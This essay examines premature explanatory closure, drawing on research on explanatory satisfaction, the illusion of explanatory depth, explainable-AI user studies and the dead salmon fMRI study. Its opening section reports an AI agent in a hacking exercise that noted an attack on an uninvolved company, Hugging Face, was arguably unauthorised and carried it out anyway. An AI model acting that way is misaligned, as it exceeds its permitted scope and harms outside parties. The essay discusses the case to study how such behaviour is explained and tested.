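# Premature explanatory closure in interpreting surprising AI behaviour

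## Why explanations satisfy, and when accepting one is premature

Premature explanatory closure means accepting an explanation before anyone has tested rival explanations that predict something different and would be practical to test. Psychologists and physicians have studied this habit for decades, mostly in how people judge one another and how doctors interpret symptoms. It matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems often do things their developers did not plan. Researchers, companies and the public then have to decide what the behaviour means, sometimes within days, and they usually have a plausible explanation before they have a way to test it.

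In 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, could solve hacking exercises. One agent's written reasoning included the possibility of attacking Hugging Face, an outside company with no part in the exercise. The reasoning also contained one remark that the attack was arguably unauthorised and another that it could still help reach the goal. The agent went ahead with the attack. The essay *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me about the gap* gives the explanation most readers turn to: the model knew it shouldn't, but wanted success badly enough to do it anyway.

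Another explanation fits the same transcript. Perhaps training had made the model likely to write cautious sentences at such moments, and those sentences had no influence on what it did next. Both explanations sound right, and rereading the transcript will not show which one is correct. A better test is to change the transcript so that the concern is stronger. This should sometimes stop the agent if the concern had counted against the attack and been outweighed, but it should change nothing if the remark had no influence.

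### Closure, premature and otherwise

Explanatory closure is the point at which people accept an explanation and stop looking for others. This is usually harmless. For example, if a driver's car won't start and she finds that the headlights were on all night, she doesn't go on to inspect the fuel pump.

Closure is premature when a rival explanation was available and a practical test could have distinguished it from the favourite, but nobody ran the test before accepting the favourite. If the rival predicts exactly what the favourite predicts, no test can separate them. If testing the rival would take a year, it may be a good reason to say "probably", but an investigator who has to act this week is not careless to leave it untested. How much testing is reasonable also depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a company about to retrain a model used by millions of people should run more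 tests than someone posting a casual comment about the model online.

The definition deliberately leaves out whether the explanation is true. A doctor who diagnoses influenza from the doorway has closed prematurely even if the patient has influenza, because the doctor had too little evidence when they stopped looking. Showing that someone accepted an explanation too early therefore does not refute the explanation, and a later test that confirms it does not show that they were justified in accepting it early.

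Not everyone needs an explanation before acting. According to the same essay on the Hugging Face case, a decision to stop a system because it behaved dangerously can be sound even when nobody understands why it behaved that way. Problems arise when people treat the decision as if it had established the cause.

### Some terms from AI research

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Modern language models are neural networks with billions of these numbers. Training automatically adjusts them. One common form of training pushes the network to predict the next word of existing text. In another, a person or a program scores the network's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the score a reward, though the word does not imply that the network enjoys anything.

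Developers choose the training data and the scoring, but they do not write the rules the finished network follows, so they can be as puzzled by a model as anyone else.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every input, unlike the network's adjustable numbers, which stay fixed once training ends. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation or from the inputs that influence it.

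Many current models write out reasoning text, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text may record how the model reached its answer, as readers are tempted to assume, but it is also an output shaped by training, and whether it influenced the action needs to be tested. Companies and outside investigators both write post-mortems, which are accounts of what happened in an incident and why, and they often quote the chain of thought as evidence.

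### What makes an explanation satisfying

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed that people have a drive to work out the causes of things, and that the feeling of having explained something is the experience of satisfying that drive. Gopnik compared this feeling to orgasm. As Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) summarise the comparison in *Motivated to learn*, sexual pleasure motivates behaviour that supports reproduction, and the pleasure of explanation motivates inquiry that supports learning about causes. Gopnik accepted that the link between the pleasure and the result is contingent, so people can have the pleasure of explanation without learning about causes.

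Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, describes the "sense of understanding" as the feeling that an account fits and that the question has an adequate answer. Trout treats this feeling as a kind of confidence that two well-documented biases help to produce. People are overconfident in general, and hindsight makes whatever happened look more predictable than it was. The feeling can accompany false explanations. Galen felt he understood melancholy when he traced it to black bile, and Ptolemy had an orderly account of why the earth must sit at the centre of the universe. Trout argues that the feeling can be so comfortable that people stop looking for an explanation once they feel they understand.

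Trout argues that the feeling of satisfaction does not distinguish correct explanations, such as Darwin's, from mistaken ones, such as Galen's. A satisfying explanation can still be true. Darwin found natural selection satisfying, and the physicist Jean Perrin wrote with evident wonder about the evidence for molecules. When the philosopher Henk de Regt read Trout as dismissing understanding altogether, *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* called that a fundamental misinterpretation. One weakness in Trout's case is that a list of famous errors shows that the feeling can mislead, but not how often it does. Finding that out requires measurements.

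Explanations of surprising behaviour nearly always come after the behaviour, so they are open to hindsight bias. The review *Hindsight bias* (2012) reports that people selectively recall information that agrees with what they now know, and mistake the ease of making sense of an outcome for a sign that it was likely all along. Wanting to see the world as orderly, and to avoid blame, strengthens the bias. One consequence is that people fixate on a single causal story and neglect other reasonable ones. The essay on the Hugging Face case points out that, had the agent stopped, one could have written just as convincingly that it understood the boundary and decided to respect it. A way of explaining that fits either outcome this easily gives no reason to have expected the one that occurred.

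People are also drawn to simple explanations. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked participants to diagnose aliens on an invented planet. An alien had two symptoms, which could be caused by one disease that produces both or by two diseases that produce one each. By varying how common the diseases were, Lombrozo could make the pair more probable than the single disease.

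Participants still leaned toward the single disease. They gave the simpler explanation a higher starting probability, and on average they switched to the two-disease explanation only when the odds favoured it by about four to one. Those who committed to a simple but unlikely diagnosis later overestimated how common that disease was, so choosing an explanation changed how they saw the evidence. Participants abandoned their preference for the simpler explanation when the probabilities clearly supported the two-disease one.

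Preferring a single cause is often reasonable. If two diseases each strike one alien in fifty, independently of each other, only one alien in 2,500 will have both. The experiments show people applying a sensible rule too strongly. But people don't always prefer simpler explanations. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared simple and complex explanations under three arrangements of causes and effects. Their preference for simplicity was strong when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, and modest when the two causes had to act together to produce a single effect. It reversed in the third arrangement. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists studies in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causal factors, and explanations that added only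 an empty label for the thing explained.

The best-known experiments on empty additions concern neuroscience. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was circular, and said that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants saw one of these explanations with an added statement that did not help explain the effect, namely that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

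The study covered 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings that novices and students gave bad explanations. It did not raise experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues repeated the work with 887 undergraduates, who rated the "curse of knowledge" item over many years of a lecture course, and with 430 people online, who were given all 18 original items. The students gave their highest ratings to good explanations without the neuroscience. Online, the added neuroscience raised ratings mainly among less expert readers. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments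 with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople.

People rated good explanations only slightly higher than circular ones, which merely restate the finding, and this is perhaps more worrying than the effect of the neuroscience. On a scale from −3 to +3, the online participants gave good explanations an average of 0.89 and circular ones 0.20. Some experienced neuroscientists gave circular explanations two or three points.

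The appeal of neuroscience may be one instance of a broader preference for reductive detail, meaning detail about the smaller parts or more basic processes that make up a thing. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) used the same design in six fields, from physics to social science, and had experts confirm that the added details explained nothing further. Readers still preferred the explanations with the details. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, tried to replicate this result in three preregistered experiments, some with identical materials, and did not find the effect. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records another failure to replicate it, in a student project. The student project deserves less weight because it also found no clear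 preference for good explanations over bad ones, a preference that appears in nearly all other studies.

In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found with 322 participants that length and neuroscience each made explanations more satisfying independently, so length does not account for the neuroscience effect. Together, these studies support a small effect for neuroscience, but an effect for reductive detail in general is doubtful. Explanations of AI behaviour are full of reductive detail. A sentence about reward or activations may identify a cause or may only restate the behaviour in smaller units, and readers cannot safely judge which from how satisfying they find it.

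### Whether satisfaction tracks learning

If satisfying explanations usually taught people something, the failures above would be tolerable exceptions. Liquin and Lombrozo ran five studies to test whether satisfaction selectively rewards people for explanations that teach them something useful, or simply keeps them interested in explanations, good or bad.

In the first study, 184 adults read answers to questions such as why some stars explode, and rated each answer for satisfaction and for how much it had taught them. The two ratings rose together. The second study, with 396 adults and explanations from textbooks, found the same and added a four-question multiple-choice test. A one-standard-deviation rise in test score predicted a change in satisfaction of −0.04 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same rise in people's ratings of their own learning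 predicted an increase of 0.31. Test scores did not predict those ratings either, so readers were poor judges of how much they had learned.

Liquin and Lombrozo acknowledge that a four-question quiz is a coarse measure. Their third study therefore asked 320 people to write the explanation out from memory, and used software to measure how close they came to the original. This time satisfaction was linked to recall, with a coefficient of 0.12. In the fourth study, with 525 people and a mixture of good and circular explanations, the link was weak for the good ones (0.08) and absent for the circular ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use satisfaction as a check, because the feeling carried no information when the explanation was bad.

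The fourth study also tested reductive details, which raised satisfaction slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but did not improve recall. Readers' belief that they had learned something relevant statistically accounted for the whole increase. So these readers liked the explanation because they thought it had told them why the thing happened, not simply because the jargon impressed them.

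For the last study, with 204 people, Liquin and Lombrozo invented an assessment. They told 101 participants that it predicted which explanations they would learn most from, and the other 103 that it predicted which ones they would find most satisfying. In fact, the labels shown above the explanations were random. People found an explanation more satisfying, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, when it was labelled "high learning". In the other group, a label predicting high satisfaction raised people's estimates of how much they had learned. Each judgment can therefore raise the other without any change in the explanation.

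Liquin and Lombrozo call the result "imperfectly aligned motivation". Satisfaction does steer people toward learning, but it depends on how much they think they have learned, and they can be wrong about that. This conclusion is milder than Trout's and better supported. Liquin and Lombrozo acknowledge, however, that recall and quizzes may miss the sort of learning that matters most. Someone who understands an explanation should be able to predict new cases from it, and none of the five studies tested that. People also tend to overrate their grasp of a mechanism until they have to explain it, a related error known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

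### Why people stop looking

A satisfying but wrong explanation can do little harm if people keep checking it, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that they tend not to. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, Nguyen (2021) starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention and can finish almost none of their inquiries. They need some rough signal that they have thought enough about one matter and can move on to the next. Nguyen proposes that the feeling of clarity is one such signal, so people tend to keep thinking while they are confused and stop when the matter feels clear.

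On this view, stopping when things feel clear is a reasonable habit for busy people and need not involve stupidity or laziness. Real understanding lets a person sort cases, see connections and produce new explanations with ease. But anything else that produces the same ease will also produce the feeling of clarity, and the person will stop before finding the flaws. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which explain every event through one hidden struggle, and numerical rankings, which make a messy comparison look finished. Nguyen is mostly concerned with people who deliberately exploit this, but allows that an environment can have the same effect when nobody intends it.

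Nguyen supports the proposal with research on fluency, the ease with which people process information. People are more likely to believe a statement when it is familiar or printed in a more legible typeface. These findings show that ease affects belief, but not that clarity ends inquiry, and Nguyen says the central claim is a supposition that needs more empirical work. In its favour, Nguyen argues that it would unify many observations from psychology, history and sociology. An argument of this kind may, on Trout's account, produce a strong sense of understanding.

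Liquin and Lombrozo's second study provides evidence against the simple view that satisfaction with an answer turns inquiry off. People's curiosity about a question did fall, on average, after they read the answer, but it fell no further for those who found the answer more satisfying. If anything, satisfied readers were more curious about the question they had just had answered, and about related questions as well.

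Two things reduce the conflict. First, the answers in that study were all real explanations from textbooks, and earlier work suggests that children are less likely to ask again after receiving any explanation than after a circular reply. Second, and more importantly, being curious about a topic is different from looking for a rival explanation of it. A researcher who has prematurely accepted that an agent "wanted to win" may become intensely curious about when it wants to win and how much, and run a dozen experiments on those questions without testing whether "wanting" was the right idea.

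In a 1996 review in *Psychological Review*, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster described a motive for stopping the search for an explanation. They called it the need for closure and defined it as the desire for a definite answer, any answer, over confusion and ambiguity. People who feel this need "seize" on early information that offers an answer, because they want closure soon, and then "freeze" on that answer, because they want closure to last. The need is stronger in some people than in others. Time pressure, fatigue and noise also raise it, and it falls when people expect to be held accountable for a mistake.

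One of the experiments behind the theory separates seizing from freezing fairly well. Participants discussed a legal case with a partner, some of them next to a noisy printer. The noise made participants harder to persuade if they had already received enough information to form an opinion, and easier to persuade if they had no basis for one. A wish to have the matter settled explains both results, whereas general stubbornness would explain only the first and general gullibility only the second. Staff at an AI company are under time pressure and tired in the week after an embarrassing incident, but the company also has to answer for its mistakes, so the theory does not clearly predict what it will do.

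Mark Graber and colleagues (2005) examined 100 cases of diagnostic error in internal medicine, 90 of which involved injury to the patient, including 33 deaths. Faulty thinking contributed to about three quarters of the cases, usually alongside organisational failures such as poor communication. The most common fault in thinking was premature closure, which they defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Lack of medical knowledge was much less common, and the doctors mostly knew about the disease they missed.

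These figures cannot show how dangerous early closure is, because Graber and colleagues selected cases that had gone wrong. Doctors almost certainly also settle early on many correct diagnoses, which a study of errors leaves out. The reviewers also knew the right answer when they judged which alternatives had been reasonable, so hindsight bias may have affected their judgments. Collections of famous mistakes about AI have the same two problems.

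### Evidence that separates two explanations

Whether closure was premature depends on what evidence people had, and it is easy to have a great deal of evidence that does no work. Discriminating evidence is evidence that is more probable under one explanation than under its rival. The standard measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if explanation A is true, divided by its probability if explanation B is true. Multiplying the odds that someone gave A over B beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards:

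odds after = odds before × P(evidence if A) / P(evidence if B)

Two accounts could explain the behaviour of the agent that wrote a remark about authorisation and then attacked anyway. In A, the remark counted against the attack, but the goal outweighed it. In B, the remark had no effect on what the agent did. A reader who finds A more natural might start at odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 80%.

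Now the reader finds ten more transcripts in which an agent voices a concern and carries on. B also predicts concerns followed by attacks. If each transcript is equally probable on either account, each has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do all ten together. The odds remain 4 to 1, even though the transcripts feel like strong support for A and the reader has grown more confident.

A different kind of test would move the odds. Researchers can return to the point just after the remark, delete it, and let the model continue many times over, a method called resampling. Suppose that with the remark in place the agent attacks in about half of the runs. If A is right, deleting the remark should make attacks more common. Say there is an 80% chance of seeing a clear rise if A is true, and a 10% chance of seeing one by luck if B is true. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

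| Result of deleting the remark | Likelihood ratio, A to B | Odds after, from 4 to 1 | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks clearly rise | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| No clear rise | 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22 | 0.89 to 1 | 47% |

One practical test would either make the leading explanation, A, nearly certain or reduce its probability to about 50%. Someone who announced A as the explanation before running the test would have accepted it prematurely, even if the result then supported A.

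The calculation compares only the explanations included in it, so a result can favour A over B by 8 to 1 when both are false and nobody has thought of the true explanation, C. In this example, the same concern might appear in several places in the transcript, so that if one sentence were deleted, the others could still have the same effect. Then the attacks would not rise, and A would look worse than it should.

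Perrin's work on molecules, which Trout cites as a case where satisfaction and truth coincided, is an example of strong discriminating evidence. Perrin had estimates of the same molecular quantity from widely different phenomena, and they agreed. This agreement is expected if molecules exist, but there would be little reason for it if they were only a convenient fiction. Galen may have felt the same satisfaction as Perrin, but only Perrin had a result that would have been very surprising if he were wrong.

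The same distinction separates two common kinds of experiment on a neural network's internals. The essay on the Hugging Face case also reports a study of a small network, with about 600,000 adjustable numbers, that had learned to add three-digit numbers. Its author first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. The probes recovered the digits of the answer perfectly, but they would also have done so if the activations contained that information and the network didn't use it. Their success is therefore only weak evidence that they had found where the network works out its answer.

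The author then took activations from one addition problem, inserted them into the network while it was working on another, and checked whether the output changed as predicted. This test, called activation patching, is much better at distinguishing information the network uses from information it doesn't use, because swapping unused information should not change the output. The author also fixed the list of candidate mechanisms in advance and tested them on problems that had not been used to find them. Some passed, but others failed on the new problems even though they had closely matched the arithmetic on the examples where the author found them.

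## The illusion of explanatory depth, from zips to AI explanations

In the studies of satisfaction, people judged explanations that someone else had written. In research on the illusion of explanatory depth, participants try to explain something themselves, and many then find they know less than they thought.

### Rate, explain, rate again

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University named the illusion in 2002, in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. They first taught participants to rate their own understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. According to Julianne Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the training used illustrated explanations of a crossbow to show what a 1, a 4 and a 7 would look like. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the rest of the procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items,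 such as a zip or a can opener, then wrote a step-by-step causal account of how four of them work. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how everyday objects work, and a zip shows why they might. Most people can say that the slider locks the teeth together, but fewer can explain how it does this, or why locked teeth resist a sideways pull yet separate easily when the slider comes back down.

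People in these studies lose some of their confidence, but far from all of it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure and the seven-point scale to an AI system in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*. Among participants working under supervision, writing an explanation lowered the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. The illusion also seems to persist when people are warned. The Skeptophilia blog post *The illusion of understanding* (2020) quotes Rozenblit and Keil as reporting that the fall was smaller when they told people about the test in advance, but did not disappear.

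Rozenblit and Keil also applied their method to facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and film plots. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) describes the illusion as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories than for mechanisms. This comparison rules out two simple explanations of the main result, that people are equally overconfident about everything and that they always give a lower rating when asked a second time. Either would make ratings for film plots fall as far as ratings for mechanisms.

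### Why mechanisms are different

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes of the illusion, which Chromik and colleagues summarise. One is that people overestimate how well they remember what they have seen. A bicycle's parts are visible, so someone who has looked at hundreds of bicycles may assume they remember accurately what one looks like.

Another reason for the illusion is that people mistake knowing the names of parts for knowing how the parts work. Complex things have parts within parts, and people who can name the top-level ones (a zip's "slider" and "teeth") feel that they also know the ones below.

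Explanations of mechanisms also have no obvious end point, because they could always go into more detail. People can tell at once whether they can name the capital of Chad, but not whether their account of a zip is complete. Finally, people retrieve facts and follow procedures every day but rarely have to explain a mechanism from start to finish, so they rarely discover that they can't.

Given these causes, a neural network should produce at least as strong an illusion as a can opener. Its parts have familiar names, such as "layers" and "reward", which people can use fluently without knowing what any particular layer does. It is also unclear how detailed an explanation of its behaviour has to be.

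The blog post also quotes a claim, apparently from Rozenblit and Keil, that the illusion makes people stop looking for deeper explanations. This resembles Nguyen's proposal that people use a feeling of clarity to decide when to stop thinking. The claim is plausible, but the rating procedure doesn't test it, because participants never get to choose between stopping and looking further.

### What has held up since

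Many later studies have also found the fall in ratings. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites findings from novices, experts and children, and Wilson lists others on political policies, economic and historical questions, and mental disorders. The cause of the fall is less certain.

Wilson describes a popular hypothesis that people fail to distinguish what they know from what others know. For example, almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, though few can say why. In one set of experiments, people claimed to understand made-up phenomena better when they heard that scientists understood them and that the explanation was easy to get.

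Wilson also considers regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move toward the average when people repeat them, but this is a weaker rival explanation. Regression raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones, so it would reduce the average only if the experimenters had picked items with unusually high ratings. It should also affect film plots as much as zips.

A better rival explanation is that people misread the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want only instructions. Likewise, someone who rates their understanding of a zip highly may mean that they can use one, and may not realise the experimenter meant the mechanism until they have to write about it. Their first rating would then have been an accurate answer to a different question.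 The crossbow examples should have prevented some of this confusion, but probably not all.

Wilson reviews experiments by Meyers and colleagues (2023) in which some participants only copied out an explanation. Their ratings also fell, though by less than the ratings of participants who composed one. Part of the effect therefore doesn't depend on people running out of things to write.

The loss of confidence can spread to devices people haven't tried to explain, and it can last. In Wilson's first experiment, people explained six devices and then re-rated twelve. Their ratings fell further for the six they had not explained than for the six they had. In the second experiment, at least part of the reduction remained a week later, even for devices that were new to the participants.

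Fernbach and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked people to explain in detail how political policies would work. Afterwards, participants rated their own understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing a policy did not have these effects. In a third experiment, people who had explained how a policy would work donated less to political groups.

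The moderation did not replicate in either of the two later papers listed in FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in the same atlas of replications. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) made three preregistered attempts with just over 1,000 participants in total. People again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but none of the key effects on their political views was statistically significant. Walker and colleagues (2023) found that people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy.

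Asking people to explain a mechanism fairly reliably makes them less sure that they understand it, but they may keep the beliefs they based on that understanding. An investigator who realises that their account of a model's behaviour is shallow could go on believing it just as firmly.

### Explanations that add up

Chromik and colleagues at LMU Munich studied the illusion in explainable AI, a field that builds tools to show users why a system produced a particular output. They suspected that some popular tools encourage false confidence. In their study, participants played private lenders on an invented lending site, which showed an AI prediction of each loan applicant's risk of missing a payment.

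The AI was a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, in this case 100. It used seven features of each applicant, such as credit history and number of dependents. A widely used method called SHAP explained each prediction as a sum:

predicted risk = 32% + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature 7

The 32% was the share of loans in the data that had gone bad. The explanation might show, for instance, that having three or more dependents lowered an applicant's risk by 7 percentage points. Red shading marked features that raised the risk, and blue marked those that lowered it.

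SHAP calculates the contributions with a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among cooperating players. It measures how much each feature changes the prediction when added to every possible combination of the others, then averages the results. The contributions always add up to the prediction, but the sum can hide how features work together.

In a simplified, invented example, a model adds 20 points of risk for applicants who are self-employed and live in the countryside, and nothing for applicants with only one of these features. For an applicant with both, the feature added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 20, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 10. This explanation is correct for that applicant, but a lender who reads "self-employed: +10" will expect a self-employed applicant in the city to get 10 extra points, when the model adds none.

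Chromik and colleagues ran two studies. In one, 40 people from a university mailing list took part over video, supervised by a moderator. In the other, 107 online workers took part alone. Most people in both groups reported little practical knowledge of AI. On the scale for rating understanding, 1 meant they could name the features the model used, 4 meant they understood which features mattered more than others, and 7 meant they understood how much each value counted and how features might interact.

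The online workers began by looking at predictions without explanations. Both groups then had up to ten minutes to explore the explanations, and could call up new applicants or invent their own. Next they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked and took an eight-question test. Six questions asked which of five risk bands the model would put an applicant in, and two asked which of three applicants it would rate as the highest or lowest risk. Finally, participants saw their own answers beside the model's. Their average ratings went as follows:

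| When participants rated their understanding | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The lower ratings were justified, because the supervised group answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

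Chromik and colleagues conclude that users fell for the illusion of explanatory depth, but the evidence is stronger for the supervised group than for the online group. In the original effect, people lower their rating of their own understanding after having to explain something, before anyone tells them how well they did. The supervised group showed this clearly, with 48% lowering their rating after writing. Online, only 25% did, and the average change was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the online fall came after people saw their poor results, which would make almost anyone less confident. That later fall shows that they had overrated their understanding, but not that they realised this by explaining.

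Effort may account for the difference. The supervised participants explored the explanations for about ten minutes and wrote for about eleven, while the online workers spent under four minutes exploring and under seven writing. The online workers were more confident in their predictions, even though those predictions were further from the model's. Asking people to explain themselves may do little good if they can give a quick answer.

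It is also unclear whether the explanations taught participants anything. Online participants' ratings of their understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 after they saw the explanations, but by then they had also spent longer with the model. No group took the test after seeing only the predictions, so we can't tell from the scores what the explanations added. The study does show that people could spend time with correct explanations of individual predictions, rate their understanding above the middle of the scale, and still predict the model's outputs only a little better than chance.

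Six supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, which gives some idea of how they went wrong. One soon decided that credit history was linked to the prediction regardless of the other features, then found a counterexample by looking at more applicants. All six noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. One remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and overlooked the effect of another feature, such as gender. Some assumed that increasing a feature's value would always move the risk in the same direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't. These are small examples of people settling on a rule too early.

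The study covered one small set of loan data and mostly people without AI training. Professional lenders might have reasoned differently.

### Data scientists and readers of chatbot answers

Expertise seems to help less than one might hope. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 to see how well interpretability tools, including SHAP, helped them find common problems in data and models. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Chromik and colleagues add that these professionals took the charts at face value, and that the explanations encouraged quick judgments instead of careful analysis.

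Kaur and colleagues showed that people who build such models for a living can misread an explanation without noticing, which matters more for the remaining cases here than the errors of untrained lenders. The study did not measure the illusion itself, because it did not use the rate-explain-rate procedure. The philosophical chapter *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) had already argued that scientists may also be prone to the illusion.

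Both user studies predate the spread of chatbots, which explain their answers in fluent prose. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with answers and explanations written by language models, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better.

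This error differs from the one in the loan study. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence that an answer was right, whereas the lenders rated how well they understood the system that produced it. A reader can trust a chatbot's answer about geology without claiming to know how the chatbot arrived at it. A closer equivalent of the loan study would give people a model's explanation of its own behaviour and ask them to predict what the model would do after a change to the prompt.

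The two errors may still reinforce each other. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people think they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that this illusion could grow if they wrongly think the source has given them a deep explanation. It predicts that such illusions will increase as access gets easier, which is consistent with the earlier finding that people feel they understand a phenomenon better when they think they can access scientists' explanations of it.

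### When a simplified explanation is good enough

Simplified explanations of AI can still have value. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends them against critics who say that they provide only "ersatz understanding". The critics object to methods that explain a complicated model by building a simpler one that imitates it. The simple model works differently inside and sometimes gives different answers, so the critics call its explanations rationalisations.

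Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that makes many small changes to one input, such as an applicant's salary or part of a photograph, and records how the model responds. It then fits a simple linear equation to those responses, giving the most weight to the inputs closest to the original. The equation shows which features mattered for that case. In one well-known example, a classifier seemed good at telling wolves from huskies until LIME showed that it was relying on the snow in the background.

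Fleisher accepts that the simple model is different and imperfect, but argues that it can still give real understanding. Scientists often learn from false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and is based on a model in which molecules do not attract one another. Real molecules do, but in many conditions the attraction matters so little that the law is still roughly correct, and a student who learns it understands gases better. Biologists have similarly used a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food. Neither assumption is true of bats, but they let biologists isolate the long-run benefit of returning favours.

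Fleisher argues that such falsehoods make a model simple enough to follow, show what can safely be ignored, and remove real influences that would obscure the pattern of interest. LIME can do all of this for an AI system. Anyone can invent a simple false model, so Fleisher also requires the usual signs of a good scientific model, such as fitting the data and making useful predictions.

The argument shows that a simplified explanation can provide understanding. It does not show that the people in the loan study understood the model, and Fleisher's own definition suggests that most of them understood little. By that definition, someone understands why something happened if they accept an explanation and can use the causal information in it, so feeling that the explanation makes sense is not enough. The loan study tested something close to this ability, and participants did badly.

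A defender could object that the test was unfair because the explanations described individual applicants and the lenders were asked about different ones. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down, and a LIME explanation is likewise meant to hold only for inputs close to the one it explains. The lenders might have done well if they had been asked about small changes to applicants they had already studied.

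This is a reasonable objection, and an experiment could settle it. One group would see the explanations and another only the predictions, for the same length of time. Both would then predict what happens when, say, one of those applicants has two dependents instead of three. If the first group did clearly better, the explanations would have given them real but limited understanding. Users would also need to know where that understanding stops, which the people who thought aloud found difficult. They could follow the explanation of one applicant but could not tell how typical it was.

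The wolf classifier meets the standard more easily. The explanation that it relies on snow leaves out nearly everything about how the network works, but it lets someone predict that the classifier will call a husky in the snow a wolf, and then test that prediction. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and methods before seeing the results. On this view, an incomplete explanation creates an illusion only when people don't notice how much it leaves out. Writing down a prediction and testing it gives them a chance to notice.

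Fleisher concedes that current methods may often fall short and that successful uses may be rare. LIME and SHAP, for instance, can rank different features as most important to the same decision. A loan applicant who saw only one explanation might find it clear, but could not tell from it that the other method had ranked a different feature first.

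## Interpretability methods applied to untrained networks

One way for researchers to check a method for producing explanations is to run it on a system known to lack the mechanism it looks for and see whether it finds one anyway. The best-known test of this kind is a neuroscience experiment on a dead fish.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009 the psychologist Craig Bennett and three colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the usual analysis tests each voxel separately for a change in signal. Their paper, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reports that a cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller region in its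 spinal column were significantly more active during the photographs than during rest.

Bennett and colleagues had counted a voxel as active only if chance would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a thousand tests. A typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 should pass this threshold through noise alone. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds than usual.

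Many researchers left out this correction. Of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage*, 74% had used it, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the aim was to persuade the minority who reported uncorrected statistics, but some bloggers reported that the fish was still thinking.

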